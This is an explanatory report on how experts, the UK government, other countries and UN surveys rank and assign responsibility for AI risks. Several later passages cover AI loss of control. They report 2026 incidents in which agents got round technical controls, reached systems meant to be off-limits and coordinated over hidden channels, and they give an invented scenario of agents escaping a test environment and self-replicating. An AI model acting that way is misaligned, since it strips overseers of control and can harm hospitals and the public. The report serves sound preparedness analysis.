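The mitigation scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, but a race is dangerous because each competitor has a reason not to. The 7% is therefore an estimate of the danger that remains once the competitors have started to cooperate. It does not measure how likely they are to do so.

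The scenario description was also only one sentence long. The researchers kept it short because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of national income would mean little to the experts but still sway their answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary testing while another imagined binding rules on computing power. Someone else objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody runs nuclear safety that way.

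The survey had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, so it cannot show where the next $10 million would do the most good.

### How far to trust the estimates

Saeri and colleagues chose participants for their expertise in AI risk rather than a record of accurate forecasts, because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that most good forecasters lack. But earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do. Participants also rated only their own subjects, which may have raised the figures further.

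The researchers say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. This is weak reassurance, since a true figure of 2% would be within an order of magnitude of an estimate of 20%. The forecasts also concern different events. The question the researchers cite from the platform Metaculus is about 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. In one forecasting tournament, the probabilities for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the threshold was about 800 million deaths.

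Even if the experts' estimates are far too high, the risks could still be unacceptable. A tenth of the figure for dangerous capabilities is about 2% over five years, or 0.4% a year. That is about 20 times the yearly limit that Britain's HSE uses for a single industrial accident with 50 or more deaths, although the experts' figure includes disasters that cause only financial losses.

The panel was also narrow. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Few experts from the global south took part, though one participant called it "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in richer countries. About 68% of the experts were men.

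In a separate question, which gives a rough check on the ranking, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). There was no consensus about what comes first, since even the leader got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everybody had picked three at random.

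Three of the five most severe risks also appear in this list, but competitive dynamics and false information do not. The rankings differ more further down, where overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. Perhaps people worry more about risks they don't study. Or the severity scale may have missed something. One expert feared overreliance because it grows unnoticed and would be hard to reverse, but the scale distinguishes lasting from reversible harm mainly for environmental damage. The case for prioritising a risk is stronger if it ranks high on both lists, as weapons and cyberattacks and power centralisation do.

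AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer, received low scores. But the scale measured harm to people and institutions, and experts struggled to apply it to software. The researchers left this risk out of their charts and ask readers not to take its scores as a sign that it is unimportant.

### Who is exposed and who should act

For each risk, the experts also scored the seven types of actor from 1 to 5 for both vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability combines how much an actor depends on or deals with AI systems and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong.

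The experts rated users and affected people as the most vulnerable, with median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, but gave them moderate responsibility at most. They assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, with medians of 4 or 5 for most risks. The experts rated infrastructure providers as the least vulnerable, typically at 2, and gave them comparatively little responsibility too.

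The experts agreed most about the extremes. Ratings of actors' vulnerability met the study's test for consensus in 81% of cases where the median was 5, compared with 14% where it was 3. The test required at least 90% of the ratings to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 requires at least about half the experts to have chosen 5, whereas a median of 3 can come from ratings scattered over the whole scale.

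The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 industries were. Information (which includes publishing and telecommunications), national security and finance ranked highest. Hotels and restaurants ranked low, but they shared a category with civic and religious organisations, and one expert thought this grouping hid a serious danger. In 2022, a cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including people separated from their families by conflict. A humanitarian charity that relied on its industry's low ranking could underestimate its own vulnerability.

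### Three meanings of responsibility

The responsibility score combines three ideas:

- **Obligation**: how far the actor should take the lead in dealing with the risk.
- **Capability**: how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence**: how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The actors that contribute to a harm can be different from those most able to address it or those obliged to do so. Suppose a call centre replaces 300 workers with a chatbot. The call centre and the chatbot's developer both contributed to the job losses. The government is probably most able to help, because it can pay for retraining and unemployment benefits. Who is obliged to help is a matter of opinion. One expert argued that developers do not owe call-centre workers protection, just as makers of solar panels do not owe coal miners new jobs. In this expert's view, the duty belongs to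 the company that decided to use the chatbot.

The survey asked for one overall score and did not say how to weigh the three parts. This matters most for governments. An expert who rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud explained that judges are not responsible for crimes, and that a regulator's job is to hold the responsible party to account. Another thought governance bodies had "extreme responsibility", even more than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. The two may agree on everything a regulator should do, since the first was thinking mainly about who causes the harm and the second about who has a duty to prevent it.

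An average can hide the same confusion. If a government scores 5 for obligation, 3 for capability and 1 for causal influence, and a company scores 1, 3 and 5, both average 3. Yet the government should probably write a rule, while the company should probably change its product.

This problem affects the main finding less than it affects the middling scores. General-purpose developers do well on all three parts for many risks, since they choose how a model works, have the expertise to change it and contribute to what it later does. One change to a model can also reduce several risks. The developers' responsibility is less clear for risks such as fraud or bias. One participant compared AI to a knife, whose maker could prevent stabbings only by selling blunt knives. Another argued that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy because they decide which data to collect, how long to keep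 it and what to promise customers.

Saeri and colleagues point out that these disagreements differ from those about vulnerability. Better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, but not whether a cloud company should answer for what its customers do with rented computers. Where the experts worked may also matter. Of the 227 whose type of employer is known, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 for governments and nine for leading AI companies. Most of the experts who assigned responsibility to developers and governments worked for neither.

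### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will suffer the consequences, as when a driver with full insurance parks in a rough street. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI has this problem because the people most exposed to the risks can do little about them, while the developers who could do the most would have to pay for precautions that mainly protect others.

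The gap between those exposed and those responsible is not necessarily a problem. Airline passengers are exposed to crashes that only engineers, airlines and regulators can prevent, and patients cannot test their own medicines. Binding standards, inspections and lawsuits make this tolerable by making carelessness expensive. The researchers argue that AI has few equivalents, so developers' voluntary efforts will not be enough. They suggest that regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or a duty to disclose information could each shift some of the cost back to the companies.

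The survey supports the first part of this argument, about who is exposed, but not the part about how companies behave, because it measured opinions about developers rather than their decisions. The experts also rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. One noted that every AI company's employees are in danger from the recklessness of the other companies. A developer that could lose its business has some reason to be careful, even if the public could lose far more.

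Infrastructure providers profit from the use of AI, and the experts thought most of its risks posed little threat to them. Several participants thought the group had assigned these providers too little responsibility. One said that cloud companies set the price of bias-detection tools, and that smaller developers tend to switch on whatever the platform offers and trust that it works.

### Layers of defence, or nobody's job

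For most risks, the experts assigned some responsibility to more than two actors. Deployers, infrastructure providers and users often scored moderate to high, alongside the two leading groups. Saeri and colleagues see two ways to interpret this.

The optimistic one is defence in depth, the safety engineering principle of using several independent barriers against the same accident. Suppose a developer's filter, a deployer's checks and a user's own caution each stop 80% of dangerous answers. If they fail independently, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

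The pessimistic interpretation is an "accountability sink", in which everyone shares the responsibility and so nobody accepts it. If each of the three parties relaxes because the others are there, and stops only 50% of the harms that reach it, 12.5% get through. That is more than 15 times as many as before they relaxed, with the same number of barriers.

The two most responsible groups, developers and governance bodies, could also fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to cut corners and to lobby for weaker rules. If a government gives in, it removes the protection of regulation just as developers are becoming less careful. The researchers conclude that these two groups should keep the main responsibility, and that everyone else should add protection without replacing theirs. This is sensible, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show how best to hold each actor to account.

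Some risks are more likely than others to end up with no one responsible for them. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that governments have responded faster to cyberattacks and other security threats, which fit the work of existing agencies, than to bias, job losses or concentrated power. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the study and co-founded an AI governance company, says that even if a model is perfectly secure against hackers, an employer could misuse it by uploading a pile of CVs and asking it whom to hire.

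### What the study can say about joint action

The survey did not require the experts to say whether a risk needs several actors to act together. In the press release, Slattery says that laws, treaties and "other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary" because competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down. MIT goes further in its website summary, saying that the experts themselves "point to" a need for international coordination on some cross-border risks. Some experts raised the subject in their comments, but the survey did not measure how many agreed.

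Whether a risk needs a coordinated response depends on who bears the harm, whether one actor could prevent it, and whether joint action would be worthwhile. The study offers good evidence on who bears the harm, since the experts thought that users and the public were highly exposed to nearly every risk and had limited responsibility for preventing it. But because this applies to nearly every risk, it doesn't help identify which ones need coordination.

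The results don't show whether one actor is enough. If developers and governments both score 5, it may mean that neither can succeed without the other, or equally that either could do the job alone, as when a vendor could fix a biased hiring tool and a regulator could ban it. A high score for "AI developers" also covers every company in that role, so it doesn't show whether one careful developer would make any difference while its rivals stayed careless. The survey doesn't measure costs, because the mitigation scenario assumes that the measures are cost-effective.

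The comments are more useful here than the scores. One expert wrote that governance bodies are the only actors that can efficiently defuse a race, particularly between countries. Another described developers as all rushing to capture the profits while the public bears the danger. Researchers could test these claims about how one actor's choices depend on another's. But the published comments are a selection of three to five per risk, so they cannot show how common a view was.

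It would have helped to ask the experts about a third scenario, in which one leading developer or one country takes precautions and the others do not. Business as usual resembles the case in the earlier model theft example where none of the five developers improved its security, and pragmatic mitigations resembles the case where all of them did. The case where only one did showed how much the developers needed each other.

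## How governments place AI in national risk registers

A national risk register is a government's list of dangers that could harm the whole country. How a government lists AI helps determine which officials must prepare for it and what they must prepare for. This section focuses mainly on the United Kingdom because it publishes much of its method. The UK has treated AI as a slow, long-term pressure since 2023, but in 2026 its ministers also began planning for AI emergencies.

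British officials work from the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version, for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. A short companion, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), counts 95 risks, from heatwaves to the deliberate disruption of satellites. The government omits some highly sensitive subjects from the public version, so a risk missing from it may still be in the classified one.

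### Writing and scoring a scenario

Officials describe each risk as a **reasonable worst-case scenario**, the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that knocks out services such as electricity for several weeks. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the assessments.

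One scenario new in 2026 resembles the earlier example of the attack on a town's water utility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an attacker who gets into the computers that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive software, leaving the company unable to see or control its own systems. Recovery could take several months, and people could die. The company would face much the same emergency whether or not the attacker had used AI.

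Officials then score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The upper limit of each likelihood band is five times that of the band below, so the scale separates rare events better than bands of equal width would.

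A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, which planners call "disease X", scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance. The guide calls that likelihood "high", but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the British intelligence community's standard phrase for the same range is "highly unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, since a 10% chance is high for a disaster and low for most other things, but without the numbers, the two phrases could give a minister opposite impressions of the risk.

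Officials estimate how likely accidents and natural hazards are over five years, but they use two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster. As a result, two risks with the same yearly likelihood can get different likelihood scores. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. An accident with the same yearly chance scores 4, because its chance over five years is about 10%.

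This is awkward for **AI loss of control**, in which a system evades human oversight. If an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) broke into a hospital's computers while pursuing a harmless goal, nobody would have attacked the hospital, but the event would unfold like an attack. The choice of period matters a great deal. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. If that pace held, the tasks would be about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. A five-year estimate would therefore mostly concern systems that nobody has seen.

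### A lead department for every risk

In the UK, every risk in the classified assessment has a **lead government department** that owns and manages it, according to a written answer to Parliament by Narayan (2025), in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The government also plans for each risk through that department.

In a national power cut, for example, the energy department works with the electricity system operator to restore supply, the health department looks after hospitals, and the education department looks after schools. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates their work. After the public inquiry into the covid-19 pandemic, the UK government considered moving more of this work to the centre of government but decided to keep the existing model. It reasoned that departments have the expertise and contacts in their own sectors, and that duplicating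 their responsibilities at the centre would make it less clear who was talking to whom.

The model is easiest to apply when one department is clearly responsible for a risk, as with power cuts. An AI agent might escape from one company's test environment, run on computers that another company rents out abroad, and disrupt hospitals. The technology, security and health departments would each have only part of the necessary expertise.

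### AI as a chronic risk

In the guide's terms, an **acute risk** is a discrete event that needs a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A **chronic risk** wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide's examples of chronic risks are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

The distinction changed the register in August 2023, when the government began to base it directly on the classified assessment. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, reported that the government had removed AI, climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime from the list because it classed them as chronic risks. The Cabinet Office counted 89 remaining risks, and it could write a reasonable worst case for each of them.

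Two years later, in July 2025, the UK government published a separate document on chronic risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks, including AI, the dominance of global technology companies, disinformation, and changes in cyberattacks. It gives no likelihood scores, on the grounds that estimating probability and impact works less well for risks that are systemic and enduring. A single probability for AI would be hard to interpret, since AI is already in use and has many effects at once.

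Instead, the analysts used **foresight**, a set of methods for thinking through several possible futures without predicting which will happen. They gathered evidence on the present state of each risk, explored how it might develop, and mapped how it could interact with others. The document also shows other organisations how to do something similar in a workshop:

1. Choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, so that the group does not just pick its favourites.
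2. Write short scenarios in which they combine. In the document's example, AI-designed ransomware increases attacks while a shortage of skilled workers leaves firms unable to defend themselves.
3. Work out the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.
4. List possible measures, including things to stop doing, and choose the three most important.

A ministry could learn from this exercise that training more security staff would help in most of the futures it considered. But the method does not put AI and antimicrobial resistance on a common scale, so the ministry could not use it to decide which should get more money.

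The AI entry is four pages long. It covers biased decisions, data poisoning, fraud, job losses, disinformation and easier cyberattacks, and links AI to acute risks such as biological attack. It also warns that an AI arms race between countries could make agreement on misuse harder. It doesn't discuss an AI system escaping human control, and it names no lead department. Its "example mitigations" are existing programmes such as AISI, and the document says its examples may not reflect current policy.

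The government has continued with this approach. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Government Office for Science published five plausible AI scenarios for officials to test policies against. Such scenarios help with decisions about schools or tax, where officials need to know whether a policy would still work in different futures. They help less in an emergency, when a duty officer needs to know whom to call.

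### Parliament's questions about loss of control

Loss of control entered the security debate in October 2025, when Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, warned of autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library distinguished between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising systems properly, perhaps because the systems are too fast or competitors have automated the same work. In the active kind, a system undermines its supervisors, for example by deceiving them. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, the active kind would become a significant risk.

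In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no. He replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) did include such scenarios. But a department's own register does not require the health or energy department to prepare.

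A companion question was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparation across government. Narayan's (2026) answer, in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's research and the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million to researchers studying how to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Such research may make an emergency less likely, but the question was about what departments would do together if one happened. The answer didn't mention the Central AI Risk Function, a DSIT team that, according to the Lords Library, coordinates work to reduce AI risks, including this one.

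### The July 2026 register

The new register came out on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) gives the number of new risks as seven, and names cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems, interference in democracy, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. The guide adds three: disruption to data infrastructure, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. (That makes eight, so the two documents must be counting slightly differently.)

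None of these is an AI loss-of-control scenario, and the guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. But AI is relevant to several of the new entries. The guide notes that it can make cyberattacks faster and more efficient and let less skilled people carry them out. At every update, owners of acute risks must also provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI affect the risks they manage.

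That requirement is a sensible way to handle cases where AI makes existing risks worse. If AI makes break-ins easier, the owner of the water scenario can raise its likelihood estimate without a separate entry for AI. The requirement works less well for an event that starts with the AI system itself, because each owner would consider only the effects on its own sector.

### The summer's incidents and the October measures

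Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Narayan's September statement describes agents that got round technical controls, reached real systems that should have been inaccessible to them, and tried to persuade people to act in the real world. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

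The statement committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. The next announcement followed on 12 October. Setting out its measures, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, separated work that had started from ideas still under consideration:

| Measure | Stage in October 2026 |
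|---|---|
| AISI tests of the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Under way |
| Using AI to find weaknesses in government software | Extended, after two pilots addressed 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments |
| Plans for what government does when AI agents cause serious harm | In development |
| Ways to identify and report near misses | Under consideration for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
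| British hardware that could help check developers' claims | Exploration |

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that separate plans are needed because a major incident with AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. It also names loss of control as one of the risks that the bill might better protect hospitals and utilities from.

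The near-miss proposal could be the most useful of these, since most knowledge of loss of control comes from events that ended without serious damage. Its usefulness depends largely on who has to report. The bill concerns essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, but the summer's incidents began in the test and development environments of AI developers and AISI. If only essential services had to report, the next incident could go unreported until it affected one of them, such as a hospital.

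The October statement also doesn't name a lead department for an AI agent emergency. The government is working on the response plans with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance leads the wider work and reports to the prime minister.

### What the two labels lead to

The label affects the work that follows more than it affects how seriously ministers talk about a risk.

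| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What officials write | One reasonable worst-case scenario | An account of trends and several possible futures |
| How they assess it | Scores for likelihood and impact | Evidence reviews and foresight, without scores |
| Who prepares | A lead department, with others responsible for their own sectors | Any department whose policies it affects |
| How they practise | Emergency exercises | Workshops that test policies |
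| Typical result | Stockpiles, response teams, emergency plans | Changes to laws, research and training |

Exercises illustrate the difference. In 2027 the UK plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades. Ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days responding to simulated hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Such an exercise may reveal that two departments were relying on the same generators. "The evolving impact of artificial intelligence" is difficult to rehearse in the same way because it doesn't begin on a particular day.

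### Should loss of control have an acute entry?

Suppose officials tried to write one. Their scenario might be that AI agents testing software for a British company break out of the test environment, copy themselves to rented computers in four countries and, while looking for more computing power, disable a cloud service on which 60 hospitals depend. The company cannot tell how many copies are running, and it takes nine days to find them all. (The scenario is invented.)

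If the scenario were listed as an acute risk, a lead department would have to settle in advance who asks foreign cloud companies to close the accounts, who tells hospitals when to switch to paper records, and who decides when the emergency is over. An exercise would then test those decisions. This is the best reason for an acute entry, even if the likelihood score is little better than a guess. The scenario also fits the government's definition of an acute risk, since it is a discrete event that needs a sudden response.

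Nobody has a reliable likelihood to put in the entry, but the register already includes disease X, even though nobody knows which pathogen would cause it. The comparison is imperfect because epidemiologists have centuries of pandemics to study, whereas the AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage than a national emergency would. Officials could publish a range. If estimates ran from 0.5% to 10% over five years, they could honestly report that the risk falls somewhere between bands 2 and 4, although this would tell readers little.

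As a rough check, the 272 experts surveyed gave AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which would put it in band 4 alongside disease X. Even if the true chance is a tenth of that, the risk would belong in band 3. But the experts were judging harm anywhere in the world, and a catastrophe elsewhere might do less damage in Britain.

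The choice of scenario is also open to doubt, because experts' worst cases for loss of control range from a few days of disruption to human extinction. Planners who prepared for the nine-day outage, for example, could be poorly prepared for an AI system that had worked its way into the financial markets over several months. The rule against highly unlikely extremes doesn't settle which scenario to use, because people disagree about which outcomes are extreme.

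Another argument against a new entry is that the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of power or water, whatever the cause. If AI agents cut off the electricity, the energy department already has a plan for restoring it. This approach covers much of the damage without adding to a list that already has 95 entries. But a plan for power cuts doesn't include stopping the agents from cutting off the electricity again.

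Narayan's September statement contains evidence for both sides. Narayan attributes the summer's incidents to test environments with weak controls, and judges that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". On that view, the government should enforce better precautions before it plans for an emergency. But Narayan also acknowledges that the affected organisations had all met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. If organisations can meet those standards without following good practice, then good practice offers little protection.

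The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued after the 2023 changes that the government should assess vulnerability to acute risks as well as their likelihood, looking at existing precautions, the quality of response plans and how fast an event would develop. This would help because officials could find out whether hospitals can run for nine days without their cloud services much more easily than they could estimate the chance of such an outage.

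The case for an acute entry looks stronger, provided that it does not replace the chronic one. Passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions and stop checking them, is a chronic risk, and an emergency plan would do nothing about it. The government already treats terrorism and cyberattacks both as acute scenarios in the register and as long-term changes in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It could do the same for AI by putting a sudden incident in the register and the slow erosion of human oversight in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

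### From listing a risk to acting on it

A register entry is useful only to the extent that it informs decisions. *Risk management in government* (2026), published on 18 November by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined how well central government bodies manage risks of all kinds. It found that many had improved, but mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes. Organisations differed widely in how far they used risk management to make decisions, dealt with risks that cut across organisational boundaries, and responded to emerging threats.

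The auditors found progress most uneven on emerging threats that cut across organisational boundaries, and AI loss of control is one of these. Adding it to the register would only further improve the paperwork unless the lead department also got money, staff and the cooperation of other departments.

The lead department would also need legal powers. ISO's definition of a risk owner includes authority as well as accountability, and a British department may not have much authority over an AI developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the country's AI rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, enforceable containment and a "power to stop". Without such powers, the department's plan for the nine-day outage would depend on the company reporting the problem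 promptly and agreeing to switch its agents off.

Some of the necessary authority lies outside Britain. In a September statement, Narayan described these risks as ones that "no country can address" alone, because companies develop and run the systems across borders. A severe flood and an escaped AI agent could get the same likelihood and impact scores, even though Britain could manage most of the flood response on its own but would need help from foreign companies and governments to stop the agent.

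The British government commissioned advice on loss of control of AI from RAND Europe, a research organisation. According to the Lords Library's summary, the July 2025 report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers prepare protocols for escalation and rapid containment, and that governments consider compulsory reporting. A shared definition matters because two countries can't easily help each other with an emergency if only one of them thinks it is happening.

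### The United States and China

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. The Act covers events that could seriously set back human civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from emerging technologies. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate an assessment of the risk of such events in the next 30 years and to repeat it every decade.

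RAND, the American parent of RAND Europe, carried out the first one. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and treats it both as a danger in itself and as something that could make other dangers worse. It avoids the British choice between two lists because its small set of catastrophes includes both sudden events, such as an asteroid impact, and slower ones, such as climate change.

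The Act also requires the two officials to add a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs to federal emergency plans and to test it in an exercise. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a National Risk Register for infrastructure and, in the same order, shifted more responsibility for preparedness to state and local governments. All these instructions are addressed to public officials. An emergency agency can store food and water for a catastrophe that AI might cause, but it has no control over how a developer trains or tests a model.

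China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, leaves much more of the work to companies. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society and the environment, and pairs them with technical and governance measures. It gives guidance to developers, organisations that build or run applications, and users. One of its principles is to prevent loss of control.

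Pairing risks with measures makes the framework more practical than a taxonomy alone, because a company that recognises its own risk can look up what to do about it. The framework isn't a national risk register in the British sense, since it doesn't give each risk an estimated likelihood and a lead ministry. It is also non-binding guidance, so developers have to follow a measure only if a separate regulation requires it.

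## International surveys and public views of which risks come first

National registers mostly reflect the judgement of officials and the experts they invite. International organisations have asked wider groups which dangers matter most, and in 2023 a non-profit asked ordinary Americans a similar question about AI. The results differ, partly because the respondents and the questions were different.

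### How the United Nations ranks global risks

The United Nations published its *Global Risk Report* (2024) in July 2025, but the report is dated by its survey, which ran from February to May 2024. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries took part. The report covers 28 risks, from debt crises to asteroid impacts.

Respondents scored each risk from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and on how severe the effects would be. The UN multiplied the two scores to get "importance", which has a maximum of 49. This method has the usual faults of multiplied scores, but it can rank risks differently from severity alone. For example, a risk with a severity of 7 and a likelihood of 2 scores 14, which places it below a risk with 4 on both scales, which scores 16.

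Failure to act on climate change ranked first, with a score of 37.2. "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" ranked 17th, with 31.0, equivalent to a rating of about 5.6 on both scales. So respondents took AI seriously. Large-scale war, in tenth place, scored only 1.6 points higher than AI.

The UN then asked how well prepared multilateral institutions (bodies such as the UN, through which many governments act together) were for these risks. Each respondent was given five risks at random and rated, again from 1 to 7, how well these institutions could identify each risk, make it less likely, and limit the damage. The preparedness score is the average of the three ratings. AI scored 4.1, compared with 4.3 for all 28 risks together.

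### Important and poorly prepared for

The UN calls a risk a "Global Vulnerability" when it is important and poorly prepared for. Eleven of the 28 risks qualify, including all three of the technological risks that concern AI or computer security.

| Risk | Rank by importance | Importance | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
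| Misinformation and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14 | 31.7 | 3.9 | Yes |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Spread of non-state actors, such as terrorist groups | 18 | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

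Climate change ranked as the most important risk, but it is missing from the list of vulnerabilities because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk. AI is on the list, although it ranked 16 places lower in importance. The reasoning resembles the case for funding neglected problems.

However, the two scores can't fully explain which risks made the list. It includes power concentration but leaves out non-state actors, which scored the same for importance and lower for preparedness, so the UN must have used some further judgement to choose the risks.

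AI's low preparedness score also comes mainly from one measure, the ability to identify risks. Respondents rated institutions at 4.2 for identifying AI risks, well below the average of 4.7, but about average for reducing them (4.0) and limiting the damage (4.1). The corresponding ratings for war were 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0. Respondents therefore thought institutions were about equally able to act on either danger, and war's higher overall score comes from the rating for identifying it. Averaging the ability to identify a risk with the ability to act on it can make the risk look better managed than it is.

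The differences are also small. Each person rated five risks, so at most about 200 people rated preparedness for AI. Assuming their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about ±0.2 points, as large as the gap between AI and the average.

Preparedness here also refers only to multilateral institutions. They may be very bad at stopping a biased hiring tool, but this hardly matters if a national regulator can ban it. A Global Vulnerability is therefore a risk that international bodies are thought to handle badly, whether or not it needs an international response.

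### Evidence for joint action, or a preference for it?

The United Nations asked more directly about coordination, by having respondents say who could best address each risk. Respondents could choose up to two kinds of action for each of their five risks. The options included one government acting alone, two governments, several governments, companies, civil society and partnerships.

Action by several governments received the most mentions, 2,802 of 9,963 (28%). No other option received more than 1,577. The 1,111 people rated at most five risks each, so they chose action by several governments for at least half of the risks they rated. The UN concludes that joint action by governments is "the most effective response".

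The survey shows only that respondents believe this. Nobody compared risks that governments tackled jointly with similar risks they tackled separately. The total also pools all 28 subjects. Respondents favoured multi-government action particularly for war, geopolitical tension and weapons of mass destruction, where a government can't do much by itself. For supply chains they preferred governments to work with companies, and for inequality they rated national action among the best responses. AI might resemble any of these, depending on the harm.

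The choice of respondents probably matters as well. The UN recruited civil society groups with UN consultative status, companies in its Global Compact, officials of member states, and its own staff. Together these made up about 60% of the sample, and most of the rest were academics and risk experts. People who have chosen to work with the UN presumably think better of international cooperation than others do. Respondents also answered three questions about multilateral institutions just before the one about who should act.

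The respondents gave mediocre marks to the institutions they knew. They named weak governance or coordination as the biggest barrier to managing risks, followed by a lack of political consensus. Someone can believe without contradiction that joint action would work best and that governments are bad at it. But an official deciding how to spend money needs to know what joint action would achieve given those barriers, and the survey did not cover that.

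### What changed by 2026

The UN repeated the survey between 19 February and 24 April 2026, with about 1,300 respondents, and published the results on 15 September. The UN said concerns about AI and the concentration of power "rose sharply", and joint action between governments again came first. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and North America. In 2024, AI was in the top ten only in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia.

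Preparedness for AI risks looks worse when ranked against preparedness for other risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) ranks AI 24th of 28 risks, with 28th the least prepared, down from 21st in 2024. The latest survey closed before the summer 2026 incidents with AI agents, so those incidents can't explain the drop.

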